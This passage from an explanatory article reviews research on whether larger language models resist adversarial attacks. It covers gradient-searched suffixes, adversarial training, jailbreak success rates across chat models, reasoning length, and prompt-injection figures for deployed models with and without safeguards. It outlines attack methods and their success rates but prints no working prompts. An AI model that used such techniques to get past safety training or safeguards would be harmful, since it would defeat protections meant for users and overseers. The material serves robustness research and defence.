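A small transformer by Newhouse and colleagues reached 60% accuracy with L below 2 on a much easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Its loss was lower than a larger published baseline's, although they note that the baseline may not be carefully tuned.

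The law concerns the fit to training data, so it doesn't explain the accuracy lost on internet text, which was measured on new text. Prediction may require a steep function, because changing a single word can change what should come next. Capping L also limits how far apart the scores can be, and so how confident the model's predictions can be.

Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on small image networks. They compared two networks with the same accuracy, about 45%, but with Lipschitz bounds of 15 and 7,600. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that constraining L helped language models learn artificial languages with unnatural rules, which is a different benefit from robustness.

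### Larger classifiers under attack

The most systematic evidence on size comes from Howe and colleagues' experiments on classifiers. The tasks included recognizing spam, judging whether a film review is positive and comparing the lengths of two words. Their main attack used the model's gradients to search for a short string of tokens that changes the answer when appended to the text. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that mistakes on ordinary inputs didn't count as brittleness.

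Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word lengths, size made no visible difference. Size mattered less overall in the Qwen2.5 family, where larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and one other task but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because Qwen2.5 was trained on so much text, much of it written by larger models.

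Every model in these comparisons was fine-tuned on the same number of examples, the case in which the law's bound should fall fastest with size. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so √(nd/p) falls by a factor of 39. If trained models followed the bound, and if a smaller L protected against these attacks, larger models should have been more robust on every task. They were not, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Some models may also never have fitted the noise in their examples.

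### Adversarial training and the cost of attack

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked texts. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with further rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size.

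Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each round takes more. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it. Size did help against a modified attack that placed the adversarial string near the end of the text instead of at the very end. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string appeared at the beginning, adversarial training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

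Robustness also depends on how much computation the attacker and defender each use. For a fixed model, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. When the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could maintain that success rate with less than double its own. If, for example, the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, a hundredfold increase in adversarial training would require only a tenfold increase in the attacker's computation.

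However, among models that had all received adversarial training, larger ones took more compute to attack when the same amount of compute was used for defence. Extrapolating from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. This is a narrower claim than that larger models become less brittle, because the advantage would depend on continued adversarial training.

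### Chat models of different sizes

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around those refusals. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 whose safety training followed the same method. They also tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, at four stages of its training. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests for which a jailbreak succeeded within ten attempts.

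| Model | Search using gradients | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
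| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Larger models resisted the gradient search noticeably better than smaller ones, but they resisted attacks that use less computation only slightly better. Reaching a 50% success rate with the gradient search took 20 times as much computation for the largest Qwen2.5 model as for the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each attempt takes about 14 times as much computation. This accounts for a large part of the increase, rather than a need for more attempts. For the template attack, the total computation rose less than threefold.

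The four Tulu 3 models have the same number of parameters, yet their results differ more than those of the three Qwen2.5 sizes. Later training stages undid part of the protection from the first. Safety training can also have uneven effects. In a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, it lowered the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient search from 36% to 67%.

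*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three similarly trained reward models, which score the answers of other models. They came from one series and had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but attacks that inserted sentences worked better with each increase in model size. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found cases in which small edits to benchmark questions reduced the accuracy of a family's largest model more than that of smaller ones.

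Comparisons between models from different developers can't isolate the effect of size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models. This suggests that larger models are safer, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against Mistral's model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 31% against one of Meta's with 3 billion. Without any change to the parameters, adding a reminder about safe behaviour to the prompt lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points on each of two models.

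The largest such comparison was a public competition in spring 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break the rules of their assigned tasks, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The paper, by researchers at Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, found little correlation between robustness and size. It describes GPT-4.5 as roughly ten times larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

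### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more or less. Writing more steps increases the computation for each answer but leaves the number of parameters, p, unchanged, so any resulting gain in robustness must come from something other than a lower √(nd/p).

Zaremba and colleagues attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. They did not train the models against the attacks. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring inserted text meant to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it answered questions from a web page that contained hidden instructions. With enough reasoning, the success rate of most such attacks fell towards zero.

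Reasoning helped much less when the rule was unclear. A request for dangerous information can often be rephrased as a harmless question with a partly useful answer, and an automated attacker soon found such questions at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grading and the models' policies, not to a failure of robustness. In another test, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They averaged 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed.

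*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust if attackers can see the intermediate steps. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. In the experiments in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, differences in model size did not explain how much extra reasoning helped.

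By contrast, Zaremba and colleagues say that larger training runs have brought limited gains in robustness, if any. They cite Ren and colleagues, who found that models trained with more computation did worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

### Deployed models in 2026

Developers now publish robustness figures in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Many concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that a model processes for a user. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for models from several developers on one benchmark. An attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. It was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for its predecessor,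 GPT-5.5. Other versions of GPT-5.6 were less robust than Sol.

These models differ greatly in robustness, but their developers don't publish parameter or training token counts, so it is impossible to compute p/n or to say how much of any difference is due to size.

The effect of added safeguards is easier to isolate, because a developer can switch them off. Anthropic attacked three models of one generation in a web browser:

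| Model | Success without safeguards | Success with improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

Anthropic sells Haiku as the smallest of the three models and Opus as the largest. Using a larger model changed the attack success rate by less than a factor of two, and did not always lower it. Safeguards reduced the rate by a factor of five to seven. The reduction was even greater for Opus 4.8 in a later browser test. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

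A model's measured robustness can also depend on the test. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness and doesn't mention size. The two models probably differ in many other ways too. Comparisons that vary size while keeping the training method the same exist mainly for open models, such as the three sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters.
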